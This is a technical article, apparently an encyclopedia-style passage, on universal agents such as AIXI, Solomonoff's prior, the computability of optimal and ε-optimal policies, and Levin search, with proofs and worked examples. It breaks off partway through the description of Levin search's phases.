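# Universal search and computable approximations of universal agents

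## Universal agents and what it would take to run one

A universal agent is a rule for choosing actions that is designed to do well in every environment a computer program could generate. The best-known example, AIXI, can be defined in one line, but no computer, however fast, can calculate its choices exactly. Computable approximations of universal agents are programs that keep some of the definition's guarantees and can be run. Universal search is a related method for solving problems rather than acting in environments. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter ones more time, and stops when one produces an answer that passes a check. Universal agents likewise consider every program at once and give shorter ones more weight.

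Ray Solomonoff introduced that device in 1964 to predict sequences. Leonid Levin described universal search in 1973. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) then introduced AIXI by combining Solomonoff's method of prediction with decision theory, which tells an agent how to act when it knows the probabilities.

### The agent and its environment

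At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history, and an environment is whatever produces the next percept from the history and the agent's action, possibly at random. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal.

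The sets of actions and percepts are finite, but the setting assumes very little else. The environment may depend on something that happened a million steps ago, and it may contain traps that no later action can escape. Less obviously, the setting also assumes that the agent is separate from the environment and affects it only through its actions. This is accurate for a chess program but, as Leike points out, often false for a real machine, which the world around it can alter.

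An infinite sum of rewards may have no finite value, so the theory weights the reward at step $k$ with a discount $\gamma_k$, chosen so that all the discounts together have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the sum of the discounts from step $t$ onwards. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ after a history $h$ is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k\;\Big|\;h\Big].$$

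The value is the weighted average of the future rewards that the policy can expect, with near rewards counting more than distant ones. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. The optimal value is the highest that any policy reaches, and a policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the optimal value after every history.

The usual discount is geometric, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ with a fixed $\gamma$ below 1, and it puts a practical limit on how far ahead an agent must look. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the next 459 steps carry 99% of the remaining weight, so an agent that ignores everything later misjudges the value of any policy by at most 0.01. Other discounts make the horizon grow with the agent's age. Under one of them, an agent that is $k$ steps old plans about $k$ steps ahead. Hutter found this somewhat appealing because people seem to plan their lives roughly that way.

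### Weighing programs by their length

The agent does not know its environment, so besides planning, it needs a set of candidate environments and a starting weight for each. Solomonoff proposed using programs as the candidates and basing their weights on their lengths.

A universal Turing machine is an abstract computer that can imitate any other computer when given the right program, which is a string of bits. A set of programs is prefix-free if no program in it is the beginning of another, as with the four strings 0, 10, 110 and 111. This lets the machine tell where a program ends without a separator. If each program of length $\ell$ has the weight $2^{-\ell}$, these four have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. By the Kraft inequality, the weights of a prefix-free set never add up to more than 1. This is because $2^{-\ell}$ is the probability that a run of fair coin flips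 begins with a particular program of length $\ell$, and since no program begins another, no run can begin with two of them. The weights therefore behave like probabilities, and each extra bit halves a program's weight.

If the shortest program that prints a string $x$ has $k$ bits, then $x$ has Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)=k$. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, contrasts a string that can be described as "32 repetitions of '01'" with an irregular string whose only description is the string itself. Changing the universal machine changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$.

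Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the machine's output starts with $x$ when its input consists of fair coin flips:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum runs over all programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, with each program cut off at the bit that completes $x$. The machine writes its output from left to right, never erases anything, and need not stop.

A toy machine with only the four programs above shows why $M$ is a semimeasure, a probability assignment in which the probabilities of the possible next symbols may sum to less than one. Program 0 prints zeros forever, 10 prints 010101 and so on forever, 110 prints 01 and then stops printing, and 111 prints ones forever. Two programs begin with 01, so $M(01)=1/4+1/8=3/8$. Only program 10 continues to 010, so $M(010)=1/4$, and no program continues to 011. After 01, the prior therefore gives probability 2/3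 to a 0 and none to a 1. The missing 1/3 belongs to program 110, which prints nothing after 01. Rescaling $M$ gives an ordinary probability distribution, but Hutter notes that no program approximates the rescaled version from below.

Most of the later constructions imitate the short argument for why $M$ predicts well. Suppose some program of length $K$ prints the whole infinite sequence the predictor sees. That program alone contributes $2^{-K}$ to the sum, so $M$ never falls below $2^{-K}$ along the sequence. But $M$ of a long string is the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to each symbol. Since this product is never below $2^{-K}$, the negative logarithms of its factors add up to at most $K\ln 2$. When the predictor gives a symbol probability $a$, its squared error is $(1-a)^2$, which is at most $-\tfrac12\ln a$. The squared errors over all time therefore add up to at most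 $\tfrac12 K\ln 2$. For a 1,000-bit program that total is about 347 over an endless sequence, so the errors must approach zero.

Solomonoff proved the corresponding result for random sources in 1978. If a computable distribution μ generates the bits, the expected total of squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities is at most $\tfrac12 K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant (Hutter, 2003, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*). The predictor does not need to know μ. It can still make wrong guesses forever, since even a predictor that knows μ cannot foresee the flips of a fair coin. The bound also does not limit how much computation each prediction takes.

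### The universal mixture and the AIXI rule

To use this for acting, one lets the programs read the agent's actions and print percepts. Each candidate is then an environment. The universal mixture ξ is their weighted average:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

The left side is the probability of the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The double bar marks the actions as given, so the mixture does not predict them. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below with increasing estimates. One can also sum $2^{-\ell}$ directly over the programs that print the right percepts. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) restates the known result that the two forms agree up to a constant factor for sequence prediction.

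The agent learns by updating the weights of the environments in its mixture. After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the percept, then divides by the probability the mixture assigned to it. For example, if two environments start with weight 1/2 each, and one assigned the percept probability 0.9 and the other 0.3, the mixture assigned it 0.6, and the weights become 3/4 and 1/4. If a deterministic environment would have produced a different percept, its weight drops to zero and stays there.

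AIXI is the agent that maximises expected reward under this mixture. With planning up to step $m$, its action at step $t$ is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big(\gamma_t r_t+\cdots+\gamma_m r_m\big)\,\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}).$$

The formula works from the inside out. For each complete possible future, it adds up the discounted rewards and multiplies the total by the probability that the mixture gives to that future together with the past. It then sums over the last percept and keeps the best last action, and repeats this for each earlier percept and action until only the present action is left. This alternation of maximum and average is called expectimax. The order matters because the agent sees each percept before it chooses the next action.

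The position of the sum over environments also matters. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) puts it before the later maxima, which, taken literally, describes a different agent, one that plans as though it will know its environment from the second step on. That agent would never take a step just to learn which environment it is in. AIXI plans its later actions under the uncertainty it expects to still have, so it explores whenever the expected gain from knowing more outweighs the reward it expects to give up.

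A smaller difference between versions is how they treat programs that stop producing output. In the formula above, a program that stops before step $m$ contributes nothing, even if it gave rewards until then. Leike prefers to define value step by step, so that the rewards before the program stopped still count.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound of the Legg–Hutter score, a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. This is true by definition, since the score uses AIXI's own weights. Hutter expected in 2003 that AIXI would prove universally optimal in a stronger sense, though he also showed that no agent's average reward can approach the optimum in every environment. For example, if one of two unmarked doors leads to a trap, an agent that walks into the trap can't learn its way out. Leike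 later showed that an unlucky choice of universal machine makes AIXI misbehave drastically, because the machine determines which programs count as short. A weaker guarantee does hold. If the true environment is in the mixture, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth, but its estimates for actions it never tries may stay wrong forever. An approximation of AIXI can hardly guarantee more than AIXI does, so these limits also apply to everything built from it.

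### Two separate costs

The rule asks for two computations, and they are hard for unrelated reasons.

The first is the mixture, which is a sum over infinitely many programs. Leaving out the long programs does not remove the difficulty, because a short program may run for a very long time before it prints its next symbol, or may never print it, and no general method can tell which. Running more programs for longer raises the computed total, but there is no way to know how much is still missing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) states that a program can approximate the mixture from below, but that no program can do this for AIXI.

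The second obstacle is planning, which would remain even if the agent knew the exact environment. Expectimax must examine every combination of actions and percepts up to the horizon. With 2 actions and 4 percepts, there are 8 combinations per step and $8^{10}$ branches over 10 steps, or about 1.07 billion. A machine that examines a million branches a second needs 18 minutes for one decision. Over 20 steps, the same machine needs more than 36,000 years. The earlier example, with a discount of 0.99, required a horizon of 459 steps.

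Expectimax already takes far less computation than comparing every policy. A policy for 10 steps must fix an action for each of the 349,525 percept sequences the agent might face along the way, so a naive search would compare $2^{349{,}525}$ policies. Expectimax avoids this by working backwards from the last step, which is possible because the best action after one history does not depend on what the agent would have done after another.

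No such shortcut is enough for a realistic agent. Hutter imagined an agent that takes input from something like a video camera and outputs images, with each cycle involving about $2^{16}$ bits and a lifetime of $2^{32}$ cycles. This gives about $2^{65{,}536}$ possible pairs of action and percept. Planning even one step ahead is therefore infeasible, and the agent will encounter almost none of the possible percepts in its lifetime.

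Some recent proposals simplify the planning but still rely on a mixture. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a second mixture, over policies, to predict its own future behaviour. It then needs to compare only the actions available now, each followed by its predicted behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues report that it converges to AIXI under additional assumptions, including that its mixture over policies contains its own policy. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) replaces the model of the environment with a mixture over predictors of the return, the discounted sum of rewards that follows an action. Both approaches still use a mixture over a whole class of candidates, so the difficulty of computing that mixture remains when the class is universal.

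### Markov decision processes

Planning takes little computation in one kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP), where the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent sees the current state in its latest observation, so nothing earlier in the history helps it predict what comes next.

Because the past drops out, values attach to states instead of histories. Write $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r$ for the reward on the way. With geometric discounting, and without the normalising factor, the optimal values satisfy

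$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a).$$

The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. It equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. The state value $V(s)$ is the action value of the best action in $s$. These relations are the Bellman equations, and they also hold for a fixed policy if that policy's action replaces the best one.

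If the latest percept is the state in the earlier example with 2 actions and 4 percepts, the agent can plan 10 steps ahead by filling in a table from the last step backwards. Each step has 8 entries, one for each combination of state and action, and each entry is a sum of 4 terms. The whole table therefore takes at most 320 terms, compared with 1.07 billion branches in the tree. The tree was so large only because it had separate branches for histories that end in the same state.

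Learning is easier in an MDP too. Leike cites a bound on the reward that a good algorithm loses while it learns an unknown MDP. Up to logarithmic factors, the loss after $t$ steps grows no faster than $dS\sqrt{At}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $d$ the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero. The bound holds only where every state remains reachable from every other, which excludes environments with traps like the one behind the door.

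Formally, every environment is an MDP, because the complete history can serve as the state. Hutter observes that each state then occurs at most once in the agent's life. Nothing learned in one state applies to any other, and the bound is useless because $S$ is the number of possible histories. The agent needs a short summary of the history that still has the Markov property. Leike notes that for most games on the Atari 2600, a video game console from the 1970s, the last four frames of the screen are such a summary. People who knew the games chose this summary.

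### What a builder can give up

The builder has a given computer and a given amount of time per step, and wants a policy whose value is close to optimal in as wide a range of environments as possible. This requires giving up some part of the universal agent's definition, and there are four candidates.

An approximation can give up generality by mixing over a small class of environments instead of all programs. There may then be a fast exact formula for the sum, but the guarantees hold only if the true environment belongs to the class. The planning tree is as large as before, so this approach is usually combined with some form of sampling.

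A builder can also aim for an ε-optimal agent, which need not determine which of two actions is better when their values are very close. This matters in principle because AIXI can be approximated in this way, even though it cannot be computed exactly. The approximations may still take an extremely long time, and they give no indication of when they are close enough.

The definition of a universal agent can take computation time into account. One way is to give slow programs less weight, as Levin's search does when it looks for a checkable answer. Another is to set a hard limit. In the report that introduced AIXI, Hutter also constructed a version that considers only policies of at most $l$ bits and $t$ units of time. Choosing each action takes time of order $t\cdot 2^{l}$, which is finite but already about $10^{30}$ times $t$ for policies of 100 bits, the length of about a dozen characters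 of text.

The last candidate is the detail of the history. A feature map, which assigns each history to one of a small number of states, reduces both learning and planning to the scale of an MDP. The difficulty is then in finding the map. If the map merges two histories that the agent needed to tell apart, this can reduce its reward for as long as it runs.

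## What cannot be computed, and how closely it can be approached

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can compute AIXI's actions, whichever universal machine one chooses. The infinite sum in AIXI's definition does not prove this by itself, because another calculation might have produced the same actions. They also showed that how far AIXI is from being computable depends on seemingly minor details of its definition. Under some versions of the definition, a program's successive guesses converge to an ε-optimal AIXI, although the program does not indicate when they have converged.

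### An environment that simulates the agent

The proof is easiest to follow for prediction, which involves no actions. Suppose a program could calculate the probability that Solomonoff's prior $M$ gives to the next bit. Another program could then use it to print a sequence that always goes against the prediction: 0 whenever $M$ gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. $M$ gives each bit of this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first $t$ bits at most $2^{-t}$. But if a program of $K$ bits prints a sequence, $M$ gives every initial segment of it a probability of at least $2^{-K}$. If the printing program has 1,000 bits, the two bounds contradict each other at bit 1,001. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this argument to show that $M$ is not computable.

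For AIXI, an environment takes the place of the sequence.

1. Assume that some program computes AIXI's action after every history. Call this policy $\pi$.
2. Build an environment μ that runs this program alongside the agent. As long as every action so far agrees with $\pi$, μ pays 0. From the first action that differs, it pays 1 at every step forever.
3. Since $\pi$ is computable, μ is computable too. It therefore belongs to the universal mixture and has some weight $w$ above zero.
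4. Let AIXI act in μ. It follows $\pi$, so it always receives 0. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, which is 0, so at some step the estimate falls below $w$.
5. At that step, consider a policy that takes a different action. In μ its value is 1. Because μ has predicted every percept so far with certainty, Bayes' rule has never lowered its weight, which is still at least $w$. No environment contributes a negative value, so the mixture gives the deviating policy a value of at least $w$.

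AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest value under the mixture, but at this step its value is below $w$ and another policy has value at least $w$. The argument's only unproved assumption is that a program computes AIXI, so the contradiction means that this assumption is false. Without it, μ is not a computable environment and need not appear in the mixture.

The construction in step 2 works against any deterministic computable policy, including every runnable approximation of AIXI. It produces an environment in which the policy never earns any reward, although a single different action would have earned the maximum from then on. The environment's program is only slightly longer than the agent's. Every runnable agent therefore gives up some generality.

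### How complex a good predictor has to be

Legg (2006) asked in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* how general a computable predictor can be. By his lenient standard, a predictor with unlimited time, memory and data has learned a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point, even if nobody knows which point.

For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it gets every bit wrong. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits. The sequence's program consists of the predictor and an instruction to flip each guess, so the sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor. Randomising the guesses does not help much, because a program can estimate the predictor's probabilities and print the symbol the predictor is least likely to guess. The predictor then does no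 better than chance.

Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 learns every sequence that is eventually all zeros, however complex its beginning. But no simple predictor learns *all* sequences up to a high complexity. If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, any sequence it fails to learn must have complexity above $n$. One such sequence is barely more complex than the predictor, so the predictor must have complexity of at least about $n$ bits.

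This bound is close to the best possible. Suppose a predictor stores $h$, the number of programs of at most $n$ bits that print forever. To predict bit $k+1$, it runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ bits. It then picks one of these whose first $k$ output bits match the data and predicts that program's next bit. Once $k$ is large enough, only the programs that print forever reach $k+1$ bits, and the prediction is always right. Storing $h$ takes about $n+1+2\log_2(n+1)$ bits, or 114 bits for $n=100$.

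However, no program can calculate $h$ from $n$. If one could, the predictor would only have to store $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and the lower bound rules out a predictor that short. So a predictor exists for every $n$, but no program can construct it from $n$. Legg adds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the mathematical analysis of prediction algorithms beyond a moderate complexity, because any sufficiently strong and consistent system of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable.

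The same limits apply when the complexity measure includes running time, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. They therefore also apply to speed priors, which give less weight to slow programs.

### A scale for incomputable problems

Some incomputable problems are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in the statement of each problem.

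Whether a program ever halts is a question of the form "is there a time by which it has halted?" Running the program will eventually confirm a yes but can never confirm a no. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₁. Their opposites, where running a program can only confirm a no, make up Π₁. Asking whether a program prints forever means asking whether, for every number $n$, there is a time by which it has printed $n$ symbols. This is a Π₂ question, and running the program can't confirm either answer. Its opposite belongs to Σ₂, and each further alternation between "for every" and "there is" raises the level by one.

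The class Δₙ contains the questions that are in both Σₙ and Πₙ. Δ₁ contains the computable questions. Δ₂ contains the limit computable ones, for which a program can reach the right answer after revising its guess finitely many times. For example, a program can guess that another program runs forever and change its guess if it sees that program halt. Its final guess is always right, but until it sees a halt, there is no general way to tell whether the guess is final. An ordinary computer cannot approach questions outside Δ₂ in this way. It could do so for the rest of Δ₃ if it could also consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers every halting question.

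The scale extends to real-valued functions if one asks, for each fraction $q$, whether the value exceeds $q$. A function is lower semicomputable, or Σ₁, if a program can produce rising estimates that converge to its value. It is limit computable if the estimates converge but may go up and down. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) distinguishes both from estimable functions, which are computable in the usual sense that a program can calculate them to any accuracy fixed in advance.

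### Where Solomonoff's prior stands

$M$ is lower semicomputable, since the total from running all programs in parallel only rises and converges to $M(x)$.

Prediction requires the conditional probability $M(xy)/M(x)$ that $y$ follows $x$. The estimates of $M(xy)$ and $M(x)$ never fall, but their ratio can. In the earlier toy example, only program 10 and program 110 print 01, after which program 10 continues forever and program 110 stops. To find the probability of a 0 after 01, one runs both programs. Suppose program 10 prints 01 first. The estimate is then 0, because neither program has printed 010. It rises to 1 when program 10 prints the next 0, then falls to 2/3 when program 110 prints 01, and stays there. The conditional probability is limit computable, but when the estimate was 1, nothing indicated that it would change.

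Leike gives a short proof, due to Sterkenburg, that rising estimates cannot replace these fluctuating ones. The proof builds an infinite string in rounds. Each round searches for a continuation after which $M$ assigns probability at least 1/2 to the next bit being 0, and then appends a 1. If the conditional probability had rising estimates, a program could carry out this search and print the string. $M$ would then have to assign probabilities approaching 1 to the string's successive bits, but it assigns at most 1/2 to each of the infinitely many appended 1s.

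Solomonoff made up for the missing probability by rescaling the probabilities, and the result is still limit computable. Another approach removes every program that eventually stops printing. Leike and Hutter showed that its result is not limit computable for some universal machines. Deciding which programs to remove requires knowing which ones print forever, which is a Π₂ question.

### Ties between actions

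Like $M$, the universal mixture ξ over environments is lower semicomputable. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that ξ is not a semimeasure over whole histories, because it takes the actions as given. The results on AIXI's computability only require ξ to be a semimeasure over percepts.

Suppose a program can compute estimates that converge to the value of each action. If one action is strictly better than the rest, the program can find it by always picking the action with the highest current estimate, because the estimates eventually separate. But if two actions are tied for best, the highest estimate may switch between them forever. Either action would be optimal, but to settle on one, the program has to detect the tie, which is harder than approximating the values. In general, if the values are Δₙ, Leike and Hutter's method gives an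 optimal policy that is Δₙ₊₁.

They also built an environment in which recognising ties requires the full extra level. In one version, the observations first spell out a number $n$, and the agent then chooses between two actions. Action β gives reward 1 forever. For action α, a number $i$ is drawn at random and hidden from the agent. If program $n$ eventually prints at least $i$ symbols, α also gives reward 1 forever, and otherwise the environment ends with no reward. Since every $i$ has some probability, α is as good as β only if program $n$ prints forever. An optimal agent that prefers α in ties therefore decides with each such choice whether program $n$ prints forever, which is a Π₂ question.

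An ε-optimal agent can avoid the difficulty by keeping its current choice until the estimate for another action is ahead by a fixed margin. Once the estimates have nearly settled, it can switch only a few more times, so its choice settles too. Leike and Hutter get the same effect by rounding the values to a grid, which keeps the policy at the same level of the arithmetical hierarchy as the values. The margin has to be small because the agent may lose a little at every step. With a geometric discount γ, losses of up to δ per choice add up to at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With γ = 0.99, an agent that must stay within 0.01 of the optimum may lose only 0.0001 per choice. The tolerance can also shrink to zero over time at any computable rate, so little is lost by restricting the agent to ε-optimal policies.

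### Counting rewards from futures that end

Ties are not the only source of difficulty. When the horizon is infinite, it also matters how the definition of value treats an environment that may stop producing percepts. Hutter's original definition, the iterative one, adds up the rewards over complete futures of length $m$ and then lets $m$ grow. At the start of the agent's life, it gives

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_1}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{1:m}}\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})\,(\gamma_1r_1+\cdots+\gamma_mr_m).$$

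The recursive definition multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching that reward:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma_1}\sum_{k\ge1}\;\sum_{e_{1:k}}\nu(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})\,\gamma_kr_k.$$

If the environment is certain to continue forever, the two values are equal. If it might end, the iterative value counts only the rewards in futures that never end.

Leike and Hutter give an example in which an agent chooses between two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. Action β gives a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, $\Gamma_1=1$, and the recursive value is 0.5 for α and 0.005 for β. The iterative value of β is also 0.005. But after α, every future of two or more steps has probability zero, so the iterative value of α is 0 and the agent chooses β. It loses 99% of the available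 reward because it plans as if it were certain to survive.

The recursive definition also makes the value easier to approximate. Rewards are never negative, so extending the horizon $m$ never lowers the sum. Nor does running the program longer, because its estimates of the probabilities approach them from below. A single program can therefore increase the horizon and the running time together and approach the sum from below. To find the value after a given history, the program must also divide by the probability of that history, which it can likewise approximate from below. The optimal value is thus a ratio of two lower semicomputable numbers, so it is limit computable for the same reason as the conditional of $M$. An ε-optimal policy need not be harder to compute than the values, so such a policy can be limit computable as well.

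This does not work for the iterative value, which can fall as the horizon grows. An environment that ends at step 1,000 contributes its rewards for horizons up to 1,000 and nothing for longer ones. A program would have to finish estimating the value for each horizon before going on to the next, but the estimation never finishes. The iterative value and the policies based on it are therefore one level higher.

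The table gives Leike and Hutter's classification. The classes outside the brackets are upper bounds for every universal machine. The brackets contain hardness results proved only for particular machines.

| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Known computable environment that never ends | Δ₂ | Δ₁ (computable) |
| AIXI, finite lifetime | Δ₃ (Σ₁-hard) | Δ₂ (Σ₁-hard) |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, recursive value | Δ₃ (Σ₁-hard) | Δ₂ (Σ₁-hard) |
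| AIXI, infinite horizon, iterative value | Δ₄ (Π₂-hard) | Δ₃ (Π₂-hard) |

For one fixed, finite lifetime, the best policy is a finite table of actions, and some program contains that table, even if nobody knows which one. The question of computability is therefore only meaningful for a single program that takes any finite lifetime and returns a policy for it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance, rather than as the chance that the agent dies, which is the usual reading. Some hypotheses have stopped making predictions, and their probability could belong to any continuation. One way to compute a value under this ignorance is with the Choquet integral, which extends expected values to non-additive probabilities and here assumes the worst continuation. If rewards are never negative and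 can be 0, the worst continuation gives zero reward, and the result equals the recursive value.

With other rewards, the two readings can lead to different choices. In one of their examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but each time has a 1/2 chance of ending the environment before the reward is given. With discounts 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 has value 1. If missing probability means death, always taking action 2 has value 2/3, so action 1 is better. Under the pessimistic reading, the lost futures still give 1 per step, the lowest reward in this environment. Always taking action 2 then has value 4/3, so it is the better policy.

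Wyeth and Hutter show that the pessimistic value can be approximated from below for a wide class of goals, including ones not expressed as rewards. If missing probability is instead read as a chance of death, the value can lose this property when rewards may be negative. They note that approximation from below does not directly improve the result for ε-optimal AIXI, which only needs limit computable values, but it can help prove that the time-bounded agent AIXItl converges to AIXI. They know of no strong argument that missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death, but they accept that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism.

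### Results that depend on the machine

A problem is Σ₁-hard if a solution to it would answer every Σ₁ question, including every halting question. To show that ε-optimal AIXI can be this hard, Leike and Hutter chose a universal mixture that gives weight 1/2 to one specially built environment and 1/8 to an ordinary universal mixture. The special environment behaves like the ordinary mixture until the observations encode a number $n$. After that, action α gives a reward of 1/2 forever. Action β gives a reward of 1 forever if program $n$ halts, and otherwise ends the environment.

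If program $n$ halts, β gains $\tfrac12\cdot1-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$ over α in the special environment. The rest of the mixture can reduce this gain by at most 1/8, so β is better by at least 1/8. If program $n$ does not halt, α is better by at least 1/8, by the same calculation. An agent that stays within 1/9 of the optimum therefore has to choose correctly every time, and its choices decide the halting problem.

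The mixture is artificial, since half of its weight is on an environment designed to pose halting questions. For an arbitrary machine, Leike and Hutter prove only that exactly optimal AIXI is not computable. The argument with the simulating environment does not extend to ε-optimal agents, because it relies on a gain that may be as small as $w$, the weight of that environment, and an agent that tolerates a loss of ε can ignore a smaller gain. These results leave open whether ε-optimal AIXI is computable on some more natural machine.

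### Planning in a known environment

If the agent knows its environment, and the environment is computable and never ends, a program can find an ε-optimal policy and stop. It ignores everything after the point where the remaining discounts sum to less than ε/2 of the total, and runs expectimax up to that point. So when an ε-optimal AIXI is incomputable, the cause is the mixture, not the planning. Even in such a known environment, exactly optimal policies are only limit computable, because actions can tie in value.

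Computable planning can still take far too long, and Leike and Hutter cite several results on its complexity. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning in a Markov decision process is P-complete. This means that it can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but is among the hardest such problems, which researchers do not expect parallel machines to speed up much.

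Planning becomes harder if the agent cannot see the state directly. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives only observations that may fit several states, so it has to plan with its beliefs about the hidden state, which can differ after every history. In 2000 Mundhenk and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some policy's expected value exceeds a given threshold. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but every known method for the hardest ones takes exponential time in the worst case. Sabbadin and colleagues found in 2007 that the decision problem remains PSPACE-complete when actions only gather information and never change the hidden state. Madani and colleagues proved that planning in POMDPs is undecidable with an infinite horizon.

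### Converging without a stopping time

A limit computable policy has an anytime algorithm. The builder can interrupt it at any moment and use the action it currently recommends, and if it runs long enough, its recommendation becomes correct and stays correct. Leike and Hutter require any ideal agent to be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate a policy that isn't, and such an ideal would be useless as a guide for practical research.

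A limit computable agent can have some guarantees that AIXI lacks. AIXI can explore too little, whereas Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Leike and Hutter replaced the optimal policies in BayesExp with approximately optimal ones and obtained a limit computable agent whose shortfall from the optimal value, averaged over time, vanishes in every computable environment. No computable deterministic agent can achieve this, because a computable environment can simulate the agent and give it reward 0 at every step.

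The same level also suffices for agents that have to predict each other. The simulation argument suggests that an agent like AIXI must be more powerful than its environment. Two agents cannot both meet this requirement if each is part of the other's environment. Leike describes a solution that uses reflective oracles, which answer queries about the probable output of programs that may query the same oracle. A program could query the oracle about which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other one. The oracle answers at random, so each output has probability 1/2 and there is no contradiction. Leike proved that one such oracle is limit computable. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles in their theory of agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict.

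None of these constructions has a known time at which to stop, and further analysis cannot supply one. If a program could calculate how long to run the estimates of $M$ to reach a given accuracy, it could run them for that long and stop, and $M$ would be estimable. The argument using the sequence that goes against every prediction, with small changes, shows that $M$ is not estimable. So no computable function, however large, bounds the waiting time.

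*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) regards incomputability as a serious objection, because nobody can use the exact method to predict or decide anything, and this seems to undermine its role as a foundation for artificial intelligence. Solomonoff answered in 1997 that an incomputable method can still serve as a "gold standard" for methods that can be run. Researchers can use this standard to compare definitions and prove theorems without needing a stopping time. It is less helpful for deciding when to stop a running program, because nobody can measure how far the program's current guess is from the standard. That decision requires some other signal, such as a test of the answer itself.

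## Searching for an answer that can be checked: Levin search

Many problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Any computer can multiply two large prime numbers quickly, but nobody knows a fast general method for recovering them from their product. In general, we are given a value $x$ and a function $g$ that a computer can evaluate quickly, and we want to find some $y$ with $g(y)=x$. For factoring, $y$ is a pair of numbers greater than 1 and $g$ multiplies them. For theorem proving, $y$ is a proof and $g$ returns the statement it proves.

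Levin search can stop once an answer passes the check, whereas approximations of Solomonoff's prior have no such signal for when to stop. Because of this check, Levin search can run even programs that print nonsense or never halt.

### Running every program in phases

The programs form a prefix-free set, and each of them receives $x$ as input. The search goes through phases $i=1,2,3,\dots$

1. In phase $i$, run every program of length $l$ up to $i$ for $2^{i-l}$ steps, starting it afresh each time.
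2. If a program prints a candidate $y$ before its steps run out, use the remaining steps to compute $g(y)$.
3. If $g(y)=x$, return $y$ and stop. If no program succeeds, go on to phase $i+1$.

Each new phase doubles the time every program gets and adds programs one bit longer than the longest in the previous phase. A 10-bit program first runs in phase 10, for one step. In phase 20 it gets 1,024 steps.

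In phase $i$, a program of length $l$ runs for at most $2^{-l}\cdot 2^i$ steps. By the Kraft inequality, the factors $2^{-l}$ add up to at most 1, so the whole phase takes at most $2^i$ steps, however many programs it includes. Phases 1 to $i$ together take at most $2+4+\dots+2^i=2^{i+1}-2$ steps. Restarting the programs in each phase therefore adds little time, because all the phases before phase $i$ together take fewer than $2^i$ steps.

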